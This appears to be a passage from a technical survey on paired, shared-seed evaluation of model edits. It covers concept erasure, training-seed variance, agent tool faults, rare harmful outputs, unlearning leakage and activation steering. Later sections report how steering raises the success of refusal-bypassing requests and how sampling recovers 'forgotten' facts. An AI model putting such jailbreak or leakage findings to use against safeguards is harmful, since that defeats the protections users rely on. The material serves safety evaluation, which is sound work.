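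The usual test is a grid with prompts in the rows and seeds in the columns, filled once by the original model and once by the edited one. Only pictures of the removed concept should change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly divides the scores into how well the method removes the target and how well the model still draws everything else. For example, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests ten edited models, each missing one of ten object classes, and uses a classifier to check 200 pictures of each of the model's nine remaining classes.

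It isn't always clear which rows should change. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, but they leave the question open. Without an answer, one evaluator may count changes in Munch-style images as a side effect and another as part of the intended removal.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

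A grid with a few familiar objects can miss most of the damage. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a larger grid from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and may add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 prompts in total. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 per model, using the same seeds before and after removal.

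The prompts form a hierarchy, with "vehicle" above "car" and "car" above "red car". Removing a concept should also remove everything below it and leave all other concepts intact. Saha and colleagues checked the pictures with two kinds of verifier. One was CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, which they used as a classifier. The other was visual question answering, in which a model answers a question such as "Is there a car in the image?" The three models they used for question answering gave figures within about three points of CLIP's on the first two measures in the table below.

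| Removal method | Concepts to remove, still drawn | Concepts to keep, still drawn | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The last column comes from prompts with two objects, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. After the couch was removed, the plant was more likely to be blue. A test that only checks whether the plant is still there would miss this.

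Saha and colleagues measured how close a concept was to the removed one by the similarity of CLIP's numerical representations of the two phrases, and by the number of attributes that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one phrase into the other. On both measures, the methods did more damage to concepts closer to the target. After four of the methods removed "cup", the share of wine-glass prompts that gave a recognisable wine glass fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. When the methods removed "blue couch", they all removed "blue chair" too. They also failed to remove some concepts that should have gone with the target but were further from it, so a model without "bird" could still draw a red bird.

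Although the seeds were identical, these figures are averages over separately scored pictures. They still limit how many right answers the edit could have spoiled, which for UCE is between 25.3% and 33.1% of the pictures of concepts to keep. Comparing the pictures seed by seed would give the exact figure for these seeds, but the range is already narrow enough to show serious damage.

Bui and colleagues found much more local damage than Saha and colleagues did. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, and generated 500 pictures of each. After they removed the English springer, a breed of spaniel, the model drew other dogs less reliably but hardly changed on most of the remaining concepts. Removing A could also harm B more than removing B harmed A. Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the scoring. Bui and colleagues counted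 a picture as correct if the right concept was among a classifier's first five guesses, which lets a somewhat damaged picture pass.

Oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) broke the local pattern and came out worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues removed. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others. It is plausible that edits damage weakly drawn concepts more because, as with tokens, a small change matters most where the model is uncertain. A grid that shows only objects the model draws well will therefore make an edit look safer than it is.

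### Thorough removal and unrelated concepts

Lu and colleagues looked at concepts with little connection to the one removed. They removed ten objects and three art styles, one at a time, with seven methods. After each removal, they generated ten pictures of each of the other 12 concepts. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the concept named in the prompt.

| Removal method | Removed concept | Unrelated concepts |
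|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |

The second column lacks a figure for the original model, so 75% could mean heavy damage or almost none. In another of their tests, the original model's pictures of the target objects passed the classifier 78% of the time. If that is roughly the right baseline, UCE lowered the pass rate by about three points, and gradient ascent, which runs the training objective in reverse, lowered it by about 26.

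All seven methods look successful in the first column. But Lu and colleagues found that a removed concept often reappeared under other inputs and conditions. The methods that did the least harm to unrelated concepts tended to leave more of the removed concept in place. An evaluator who fills the grid only with plain prompts would probably choose one of these methods and believe it had no drawback.

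In a separate comparison, Lu and colleagues used shared seeds to study what an edited model produces in place of the removed concept. They found an input for this replacement in both the original and the edited model and generated pictures from the same 100 seeds per concept. They measured the average distance, in CLIP's feature space, between each model's pictures and a fixed reference for the replacement. Because each picture is compared with the reference rather than with the other model's picture from the same seed, sharing seeds only reduces the number of samples needed.

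They also tracked the replacements as the edits grew stronger, using 25 pictures per concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors often led to one consistent substitute, while the two ESD methods gave more varied pictures. A single matched pair can't reveal this difference because it shows only one replacement.

### Distance between two pictures

Many studies replace the classifier with a direct measure of how much each picture changed. A common one is LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures and is zero when they are identical. *ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used LPIPS to compare its own removal method with four others on captions of everyday scenes. Its method changed these pictures least, by 0.25, and ESD changed them most, by 0.63. The paper also reported FID, which compares the features of two whole sets of pictures without pairing them.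 FID put the five methods in the same order, so pairing the pictures added little to the ranking when the damage was this heavy.

For the removed art styles, the same study counts a larger distance as better. ESD had the highest score here too, 0.55, but it changed the everyday scenes even more. A large change to the target is poor evidence of precise removal when unrelated images change too. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses LPIPS and similar measures only for concepts that should survive, on the grounds that these measures assume the content stays the same.

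Even there, distance is an imperfect guide to harm. Suppose the prompt is "a church" and the edited model moves a tree from the left of the building to the right. The distance is large, but someone who asked for a church would be equally happy with either picture. If the edit instead garbles the lettering on a small stop sign, few pixels change but the picture is worse. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) partly addresses this. When the target is a person's face, it masks the face and calculates LPIPS only on the rest of the picture, so the intended change doesn't count against the method, though a moved tree still would.

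Other researchers take the distributional view and compare sets of pictures instead of matched pairs. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) generates one picture per model for each of 5,000 captions and calculates CMMD, a distance between two sets of CLIP features. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) also uses CMMD, on the grounds that FID is inappropriate for this purpose. Such a measure is unaffected by trees changing position in individual pictures if the edited model puts them on each side as often as the original did. However, a set pooled across all prompts could also look unchanged if the edited model drew cats for "dog" and dogs for "cat". To notice the swap, the evaluator has to compare the sets prompt by prompt or check each picture against its prompt.

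### Variety across seeds

A row of matching pictures can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose the original model draws a woman for "a doctor" on 40% of seeds and the edited model on 25%. At least 15% of pairs must then differ, and if only 15% do, a row of four pairs will show no difference about half the time. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five removal methods on 206 concepts and found that the methods increased the original model's bias towards men and white people, to varying degrees.

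With enough seeds, pairing would be a good way to detect a shift from women to men in pictures of doctors, since nearly all the changed pairs would go in that direction. LPIPS would not reveal the shift, because it measures only how much two pictures differ, and each new picture may still be a good picture of a doctor.

Variety can shrink within a narrow concept too. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) taught a model five concepts in turn, then measured the variety in its pictures of the first, a dog. The diversity score was 1.13 after plain training and 1.66 with a method that replays stored examples of earlier concepts. Although these models were learning concepts, the same measurement would also suit a model that has had one removed. It compares the edited model's pictures with each other across seeds, which before-and-after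 pairs don't do.

### Removal that does not last

The grid shows how a model behaves at the time of the test. People who download an open image model often train it further, for instance to draw their own dog or imitate a style. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that later fine-tuning can weaken or partly reverse a removal, even when the concept seemed to be gone at release. They propose persistence as a third criterion, alongside removing the target and preserving the rest, and argue that safety in editable models should be "a lifecycle property". A developer who relies on a removal would therefore have to repeat the test after every later change to the weights.

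## Pairing training runs and agent episodes

So far, the seed has controlled only how two finished models generate their outputs. Training is also random, so repeating a fine-tuning run with another seed gives a different model. Agent episodes add randomness from outside the model, such as tool failures.

An evaluator can share any of these random numbers within a pair, but how widely the conclusion applies depends on what varies between pairs.

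| Shared within each pair | Changed from pair to pair | What the average difference describes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling noise | Prompts and sampling seeds, with the same two models | The effect of this edit on this model |
| Initial weights and order of training data | Training seeds | The usual effect of the training method |
| Tool faults, hidden states and other chance events | Environment seeds, with the same two agents | How these agents differ in this environment |

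In *Phantom Gains* (2026), the apparent effect of majority-vote self-training depended on the training seed. In this method, a model trains on the answers that its own samples most often agree on. With one seed, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With a second seed, it learned 19 and lost 29, and with a third, it learned 18 and lost 24. Someone who had trained only once could have concluded that the method helps or that it hurts, depending on the seed. McNemar's test does not rule out chance for any of the three runs, so the reversal is only suggestive.

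*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) separates claims about one trained model (an *artifact*) from claims about the procedure that produced it. The team trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers can apply a proposed improvement to all 25 models and compare each with its original, which shows whether the improvement works reliably or depends on one model's peculiarities. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Most evaluators couldn't repeat the pretraining of a large current model even once, so they can usually vary only the fine-tuning seed, and their conclusions are limited to the base model they used.

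### Training runs that stay together

Pairing whole training runs saves computation only if runs with the same seed end up with similar results. They did in Udit Sharma's *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, which simulates an economy of 100 households where a government learns by trial and error how to set taxes. In one version, the government could also pay everyone a basic income. For each of three government objectives, Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds, making 44 runs.

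The two versions' results correlated across seeds at 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP per head and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. The table shows the effect of the basic income on the Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 when all households own the same amount and approaches 1 when one household owns everything.

| Government's objective | Correlation | Effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
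|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.91 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |

The last two columns use the same runs. Sharma calculated the wider interval by ignoring which runs shared a seed, so it estimates what separate seeds would have given. In the bottom row, the paired interval is 4.6 times narrower, so matching it with separate seeds would have taken about 21 times as many runs, or more than 900.

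Correlations this high are surprising for runs that learn over a long period, because small differences could easily accumulate. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few fiscal regimes, largely determined by the seed, and that adding a basic income then adjusts the outcome within that regime. In support, Sharma reports that two runs with the same seed typically differed in average GDP by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality, the figure was 50% to 70%.

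This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two sets of highly correlated results with similar averages will have small paired distances whether or not there are regimes. A direct test would check whether the learned tax policies fall into distinct groups and whether paired runs land in the same group. All the results also come from one simulator and one kind of intervention, and Sharma leaves open how far they generalise.

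### Training runs that separate

In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which runs diverged despite sharing a seed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to play Connect Four by imitating recorded moves. One version weighted the moves by the result of the game, and the other also used another language model's scores for individual moves. For each seed, both versions started from the same weights.

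With three training seeds, the version with move scores won 5.6 percentage points fewer games. The deficit was 16.67 points with the first seed and zero with the other two. Luan and colleagues then trained seven more pairs and had every model play 180 games.

| Added training seed | Wins, game results only | Wins, with move scores | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 115 | +15.56 |
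| 2 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 114 | +16.67 |
| 4 | 115 | 85 | −16.67 |
| 5 | 115 | 84 | −17.22 |
| 6 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| 7 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

The differences average −0.24 points and range from −17.22 to +16.67. With seven differences this scattered, the 95% interval for the average is roughly −13 to +12 points, so the move scores could still help or hurt a good deal on average.

Every model in the table won about 85 or about 115 games. These runs also seem to settle into a small number of outcomes, as Sharma proposed for the tax simulation, but here two runs with the same seed often settled into different ones. The correlation between the two columns of wins is about −0.16, which is very uncertain with seven pairs, but there is no sign that sharing the training seed made the comparison more precise.

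The gap of about 30 wins probably comes from one different choice repeated across 30 games. Each model played 30 games against each of three opponents from each side of the board. If the games against one opponent from one side all followed the same moves, a single different choice would turn 30 wins into 30 losses. Something like this happened in the first batch, where ten pairs of games had different winners and all ten repeated the same two sequences of moves. In these games, the version with move scores proposed a move in a full column, used up its three attempts, and lost after the program substituted a legal move that missed an immediate win.

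McNemar's test on those ten pairs gives a probability of 0.002, but this overstates the evidence against the move scores because the test treats ten copies of one event as ten independent events. Luan and colleagues count training seeds instead, and only one of the three seeds shows any difference, so their test gives a probability of 1. Playing more games with the same models would not help, because it adds no new training runs.

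A training comparison can be clear without correlated runs if the effect is large. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained teams of eight simulated firefighting agents, either giving every agent the same reward for the team's result or crediting each agent for the burning that its own action prevented. Moghaddasi tested eight pairs of training runs on the same thirty new fires. Individual credit lowered the burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, from 26.6% to 20.9%, with an improvement in all eight pairs. The two methods' published scores have a correlation of about −0.4 across seeds. The result is convincing because the improvement was much larger than the variation between seeds, and sharing training seeds probably did not help.

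Some variation also comes from sources other than the seed. In one study of agent training, described below, a repeat run with the same training seed on a different type of processor scored 0.902, while the original scored 0.852. The study was meant to measure an average difference of 0.003 between two training methods. Paired training runs, like paired outputs, therefore need the same hardware and software.

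### Replaying the same fire

Pairing is more reliable when two runs start from the same moment and share the environment's random events. Moghaddasi's simulator can save its state at any moment of a fire, including the state of its random number generator. It then runs the next step twice with the same random draws for the fire's spread, once with an agent's water or firebreak and once without. The agent's credit is the difference in burning between the two runs.

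When Moghaddasi gave the two runs independent fires instead, the variance of the credit became 934 times larger. The true credit can never be negative, because an agent's treatment can't make the fire worse, yet 46.9% of the estimates were negative with independent fires, compared with none with a shared fire. The 934-fold increase includes agents whose action had no effect, for whom a shared fire always gives a credit of exactly zero. Among actions that had an effect, the increase was still 677-fold.

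These figures apply to a single step. Moghaddasi also replayed each of an agent's twenty possible actions to the end of the fire, 16 times each, with the same random events for all twenty. The noise in these estimates was about as large as the effects. For one trained network, even 256 replays per action were not enough to rank the actions. After the first step, different actions lead to different fires, which diverge much as two texts do after their first different word.

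### Luck and policy

A tool-using agent has two sources of randomness that an evaluator may want to treat differently. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained an agent based on a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. In one condition, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of going wrong, for example by returning an error or out-of-date information. The training method compares eight attempts at the same request and reinforces those that did better than the rest. Normally the tool faults differ between attempts, so an agent may score poorly because it was unlucky.

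Sakib gave all eight attempts the same schedule of faults but sampled the tokens for each one separately. The schedule used event-keyed noise, with each fault tied to a particular tool, record and number of tries. Unlike the comparisons in earlier sections, this design shares the environment's randomness but not the model's sampling noise. If the attempts shared both, they would all be identical.

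The variance of the reward R then splits into two parts:

Var(R) = σ²_env + σ²_pol

Here σ²_env is the variance between fault schedules in the agent's average reward, and σ²_pol is the variance that remains within a schedule. The *luck share* is σ²_env divided by the sum of the two. To measure it, Sakib took 16 requests and ran the agent eight times on each of eight schedules. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. The remaining share includes the luck of the agent's own token draws and any tendency of some choices to suit some faults, so it is not purely skill.

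The variance of the difference in reward between two attempts is 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) with separate fault schedules and 2σ²_pol with a shared one. Sharing the schedule therefore removes the 2σ²_env term, which is about a third of the variance at the start of training.

For estimating an agent's overall success rate, however, reusing a schedule is wasteful. If the luck share is λ, then G attempts on one schedule are worth only

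G / (1 + (G − 1)λ)

attempts on separate schedules. With λ = 0.35, eight attempts are worth about 2.3. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore give both the same schedule within a pair and draw a new schedule for the next pair.

### When better comparisons don't improve learning

Sakib also asked whether sharing faults helps the agent learn. With three training seeds per method, the agents trained on shared faults succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often on average when tools were failing. The gains for the three seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. With so few seeds, a standard 95% interval runs from about −7 to +17 points, so the final scores alone don't establish a benefit.

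Sakib's preregistered main test instead used average success over the whole course of training. It required an average gain of at least 0.03 and a gain for every seed. The average gain was 0.037, but one seed had a loss of 0.002, so the result missed the criterion. In another condition, where the grader sometimes marked successful attempts as failures, the gain was only 0.003, which also missed the criterion.

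Training depends on more than the difference between two rewards. The program combines the rewards into a *gradient*, the direction in which it changes the model's weights, and sharing noise can make the gradient less precise. Sakib constructs an example in which an agent makes eight attempts, each time choosing at random between a right and a wrong action. Each right action has a 10% chance of being marked wrong.

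In a group of eight attempts with four right answers, the gradient is 1/16 times the number of right answers that the grader marks correct. If the grader's errors are independent, it marks 3.6 of them correct on average, and the gradient is usually close to 0.225. If all eight attempts share the same error, the grader marks either all four correct or none, so the gradient is 0.25 in 90% of groups and zero in the rest. The average gradient is the same, but its standard deviation is twice as large. Over all possible groups, sharing the error lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9% but multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2.2.

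Nothing of this kind happened in the trained agent. Sakib checked eight versions of it from different stages of training, and sharing reduced gradient variance in every one, by 40% to 63% for tool faults and 21% to 30% for grading errors. Learning still didn't clearly improve. One possible drawback is that more than half of the groups with shared faults had eight equal rewards, compared with about 13% of groups with separate faults, and the agent learns nothing from a group with equal rewards.

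Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCC*, found a similar gap in a small version of poker. They compared betting with checking from the same position, sharing the deal and later cards but letting each run make its own random choices. Across 100,000 comparisons, sharing the cards reduced the variance of the difference in winnings by 56%. In one training test, players trained with independent cards were harder for an ideal opponent to exploit than those trained with shared cards, on all three seeds. In a separate test with a different training procedure and five seeds, the players trained with shared cards did better. A reduction in variance evidently doesn't predict which method will train the better player.

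Someone who only wants to compare two finished agents doesn't face this problem, because the difference between their scores is the quantity of interest.

### Dividing a budget

Cost often limits how many pairs an evaluator can run. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) planned to test language-model agents on 300 paired episodes per environment, with three sampling seeds for each. The episode seed fixed the environment's hidden state and the errors in the agents' observations. This plan would have needed about 100,000 paid model calls, so they ran 40 episodes with one sampling seed for their main comparison. The reduction in episodes alone makes the intervals about 2.7 times as wide.

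In one test, an agent had to choose between two doors after hearing unreliable clues about which one hid a tiger. An agent that received exact probabilities succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes, compared with 32 for one that saw only the latest clue. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many episodes both agents failed. If the other agent also failed both episodes that the better agent failed, the discordant pairs (episodes where only one agent succeeded) split 6 to 0. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven 3% of the time. If the two agents never failed the same episode, the split is 8 to 2 and the probability is 11%.

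When an evaluator studies a training method, prompts, sampling seeds and training seeds compete for the same budget. Suppose T pairs of training runs all answer the same P prompts, with S sampling seeds per prompt. The variance of the estimated average effect is

V_T/T + V_P/P + V_TP/(TP) + V_S/(TPS)

V_T is the variance of the average effect across training seeds, and V_P is the variance of the effect across prompts. V_TP is the variance from prompts on which the effect depends on the training seed, and V_S is the sampling noise left after pairing. As in a comparison of two fixed models, extra prompts help more than extra sampling seeds, but only more training runs reduce V_T/T.

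The next table compares four ways to allocate 10,000 pairs of outputs. It uses invented standard deviations of 3 percentage points between training seeds, 20 between prompts, 10 for their interaction and 30 for sampling noise.

| Training seeds | Prompts | Sampling seeds | Standard error for the models tested | Standard error for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
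| 10 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

For a claim about one edited model, the evaluator should use the whole budget on prompts, as in the second row. The same 10,000 prompts give a poor estimate for the training method, because a single training run can't show how much the effect varies between runs. Reporting the 0.4 as the method's uncertainty would greatly understate it.

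Training usually costs much more than generating outputs, which the table ignores. Suppose each training pair answers its own fresh prompts once. If a training pair costs c_T and a pair of outputs costs c_O, the best number of prompts per training pair is

√( (c_T/c_O) × (V_P + V_TP + V_S)/V_T )

If training costs as much as 10,000 pairs of outputs, the best number of prompts is about 1,250, based on the figures above. Beyond that, another training run is a better use of the money than more prompts. The variances can be estimated from a small pilot laid out like Sakib's grid of eight schedules and eight attempts.

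In the Connect Four study, the differences between training seeds had a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. Luan and colleagues would have needed nearly 80 training seeds to estimate the average effect to within 3 points either way, however many games each model played. As with discordant pairs, a test that counts only which method won needs at least six seeds that all favour the same method.

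Sellam and colleagues' *Multi-Bootstrap* calculates the uncertainty without estimating each variance. It draws training seeds and test examples independently, both at random with replacement, and recalculates the difference, keeping each edited model paired with its original. The spread over many repetitions estimates the error from both seeds and examples. The method needs a reasonable number of seeds, since three seeds allow only ten different combinations.

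Some interventions have little training randomness. A factual edit with MEMIT, for example, may come out almost the same each time, so the choice of fact replaces the training seed as the thing to vary. An evaluator can use thousands of prompts to measure the side effects of one edit very precisely, such as changing the Louvre's location to Rome, but has to edit many different facts to learn how much damage MEMIT usually does.

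## When a clean paired result misleads

An edit can pass every check described so far and still be dangerous. Suppose an evaluator aligns the noise, gets a clean placebo run and compares 500 pairs of outputs from before and after an edit. No edited output is worse than the original, so the company concludes that the edit is harmless and releases the model. If the edit is harmful, the company may not find out until users run into the problem, whereas a false alarm would only have led to more testing.

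Most of the mistakes behind a misleading result are just as easy to make with independent noise. The one danger that sharing the noise adds is that a fault in both models becomes harder to notice.

### Rare outputs

The edit in the earlier example raises the probability of starting a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The edited model still has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of starting none in 500 draws. Yet on a service that receives a million such requests a day, dangerous answers would rise from about one a day to about a thousand.

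An evaluator who has seen no dangerous answers can still work out how common they might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 500 clean outputs the 95% upper bound is 0.6%, six times the rate in the example. Excluding a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean outputs, and excluding one in a million takes three million. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a more general version of this bound, which also works when some events have occurred, to limit how often a model reveals information it should have forgotten.

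Shared noise barely reduces the variance of the difference here, from 0.001000 with independent noise to 0.000998 with stable shared noise. The original model almost never gives the dangerous answer, so there is almost no common variation to cancel. Safety training makes dangerous answers even harder to find because, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it pushes undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution.

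Reading the token's probability from both models would reveal the rise at once, but a long dangerous answer can have too many wordings for that. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling* instead. They steer the model until it gives harmful answers often, sample from this unsafe version, and count each harmful answer with the weight

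w = P(answer under the tested model) / P(answer under the unsafe version)

Suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and its probability is 0.001 in the tested model and 0.40 in the unsafe version. Its weight would be 0.001 / 0.40 = 0.0025. About 200 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful, giving an estimate of 200 × 0.0025 / 500 = 0.001 with a standard error of about 0.00005. Drawing 500 samples from the tested model instead would probably have produced one harmful answer or none.

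Real harmful answers have many wordings with very different weights, so the gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling needed, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method will usually underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the tested model would give. To study an edit, an evaluator could pair the original and edited models by weighting the same unsafe samples for both, since only the top of the fraction changes.

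Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the tested model without using an unsafe version. They periodically shift the budget towards unfinished texts that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

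An evaluator who uses independent noise gets the same 3/n limit. Pairing becomes useful once a dangerous output appears, because the original model's output on the same noise shows whether that draw was dangerous before the edit.

### What greedy decoding leaves out

Some researchers remove sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero, which is called *greedy decoding*. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) used it in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, where they steered models to answer from memory when the prompt contained a misleading document, or to copy from the document when the models would otherwise have relied on memory. They reasoned that with greedy decoding, any change in behaviour would come from the steering and not from sampling variance.

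That was a sensible choice for their question because the effects were large. In one model, steering raised the share of correct answers from nearly zero to 66% when the document was misleading. They also tracked the probabilities of the competing answers across the model's layers, which greedy outputs alone don't show.

Greedy decoding is a poor choice for finding side effects. An edit could raise the probability of a harmful first token from 0.01 to 0.45 without changing any greedy output, because a refusal would still be more likely at 0.55. Users who get sampled answers would see the harmful one almost half the time.

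Angell and colleagues measured this gap on 313 harmful requests. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers, then used another model to judge which were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
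| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column needs some caution, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through its errors alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is much more accurate than that. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers were wrong, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000.

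Unlearning is especially easy to misjudge with greedy decoding. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each question about invented authors whom the models should have forgotten. They measured the probability that at least one of k sampled answers implies the true fact.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
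| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the rise to the first token that reveals the fact. Greedy decoding never selects that token, but once random sampling does, the model completes the rest of the fact with high confidence.

The bottom row is a baseline for the others. The retrained model never saw the facts, yet the best of its 128 answers reveals one 62% of the time, so lucky guesses or generous scoring must account for much of the apparent leakage. NPO is clearly worse than this baseline. BLUR-NPO scores below it at every k, so its score of 0.552 is not evidence that the model remembers anything. RULE-GradDiff, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, scores far below it, perhaps because the model has learned to avoid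 even plausible guesses.

Greedy decoding was still somewhat informative in these studies. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that it ranked the unlearning methods in nearly the same order as sampling did. In the study by Scholten and colleagues, the greedy score matched the average score over sampled answers for two methods. But the sampled scores varied widely around that average, and some pairs of unlearned models with identical greedy scores had very different output distributions.

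Shared noise provides the control that Farahani and colleagues wanted without this drawback. When the evaluator samples at the temperature users will get, the two models still give the same output wherever the edit left the probabilities unchanged, provided the arithmetic matches. In the example with the harmful first token, about 44% of pairs would differ. Independent sampling would also reveal the change, but with more noise.

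### Prompts nobody tried

A paired result applies only to the prompts tested, or at best to similar ones. Evaluators usually check a few behaviours after an intervention, and side effects often appear in behaviours they didn't check.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) checked far more widely than usual. They steered three open models towards each of 67 behaviours in turn, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal. For each behaviour, the models answered 96 prompts, ranging from coding tasks to borderline harmful requests, at five steering strengths with four samples each, producing about 128,000 outputs per model. Another model scored every output on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4, and Ong and colleagues measured how each score changed as the steering grew stronger.

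Steering towards one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the combinations tested showed a statistically significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random steering directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects did not come simply from disturbing the activations. An evaluator who checked three other behaviours at random would miss every side effect 13% to 30% of the time.

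One trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the side effects, so a few well-chosen measurements could catch many of them. Side effects on safety are harder to catch this way, because safety-related behaviours fitted into the pattern differently in the two model families.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models on traits such as self-awareness, then gave them harmful requests designed to get around their refusals. The average share of requests that succeeded rose from 24.5% to 35.0% in one model, 9.0% to 26.8% in another, and 1.5% to 12.5% in the third. In the worst case for the third model, the success rate rose from 4.7% to 51.2%. An evaluator who had compared paired outputs only on ordinary questions would have had no reason to expect these increases.

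The evaluator also can't rely on the steering vector looking unrelated to safety. Earlier work that Li and Kasneci cite found that a vector did more damage to safety the more it resembled the model's direction for refusal. But Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this resemblance and the measured effect on refusal, and they warn that a low resemblance is not evidence of safety. The disagreement may come partly from their prompts, which included borderline requests but not systematic attempts to defeat refusals. Until someone resolves it, the only safe course is to test refusal itself. Li and Kasneci also learn which part of a steering vector weakens refusals and remove it, which lowered the average success rates to 15.7%, 7.5% and 2.3% while largely keeping the intended effect.

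Testing a prompt reveals little about how the model will respond to a reworded version. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One remedy is to treat the tested prompts as a sample and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probabilities of bad outputs on evaluation prompts to predict how the risk grows with the number of queries after release. This works only if future prompts resemble the tested ones and nobody changes the model again. Later fine-tuning can bring back a concept that an image model seemed to have lost.

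A paired comparison can't show how a model behaves on prompts that nobody ran, and neither can an independent one. But pairing requires fewer samples per prompt, so an evaluator can test many more kinds of prompt with the same total number of samples.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

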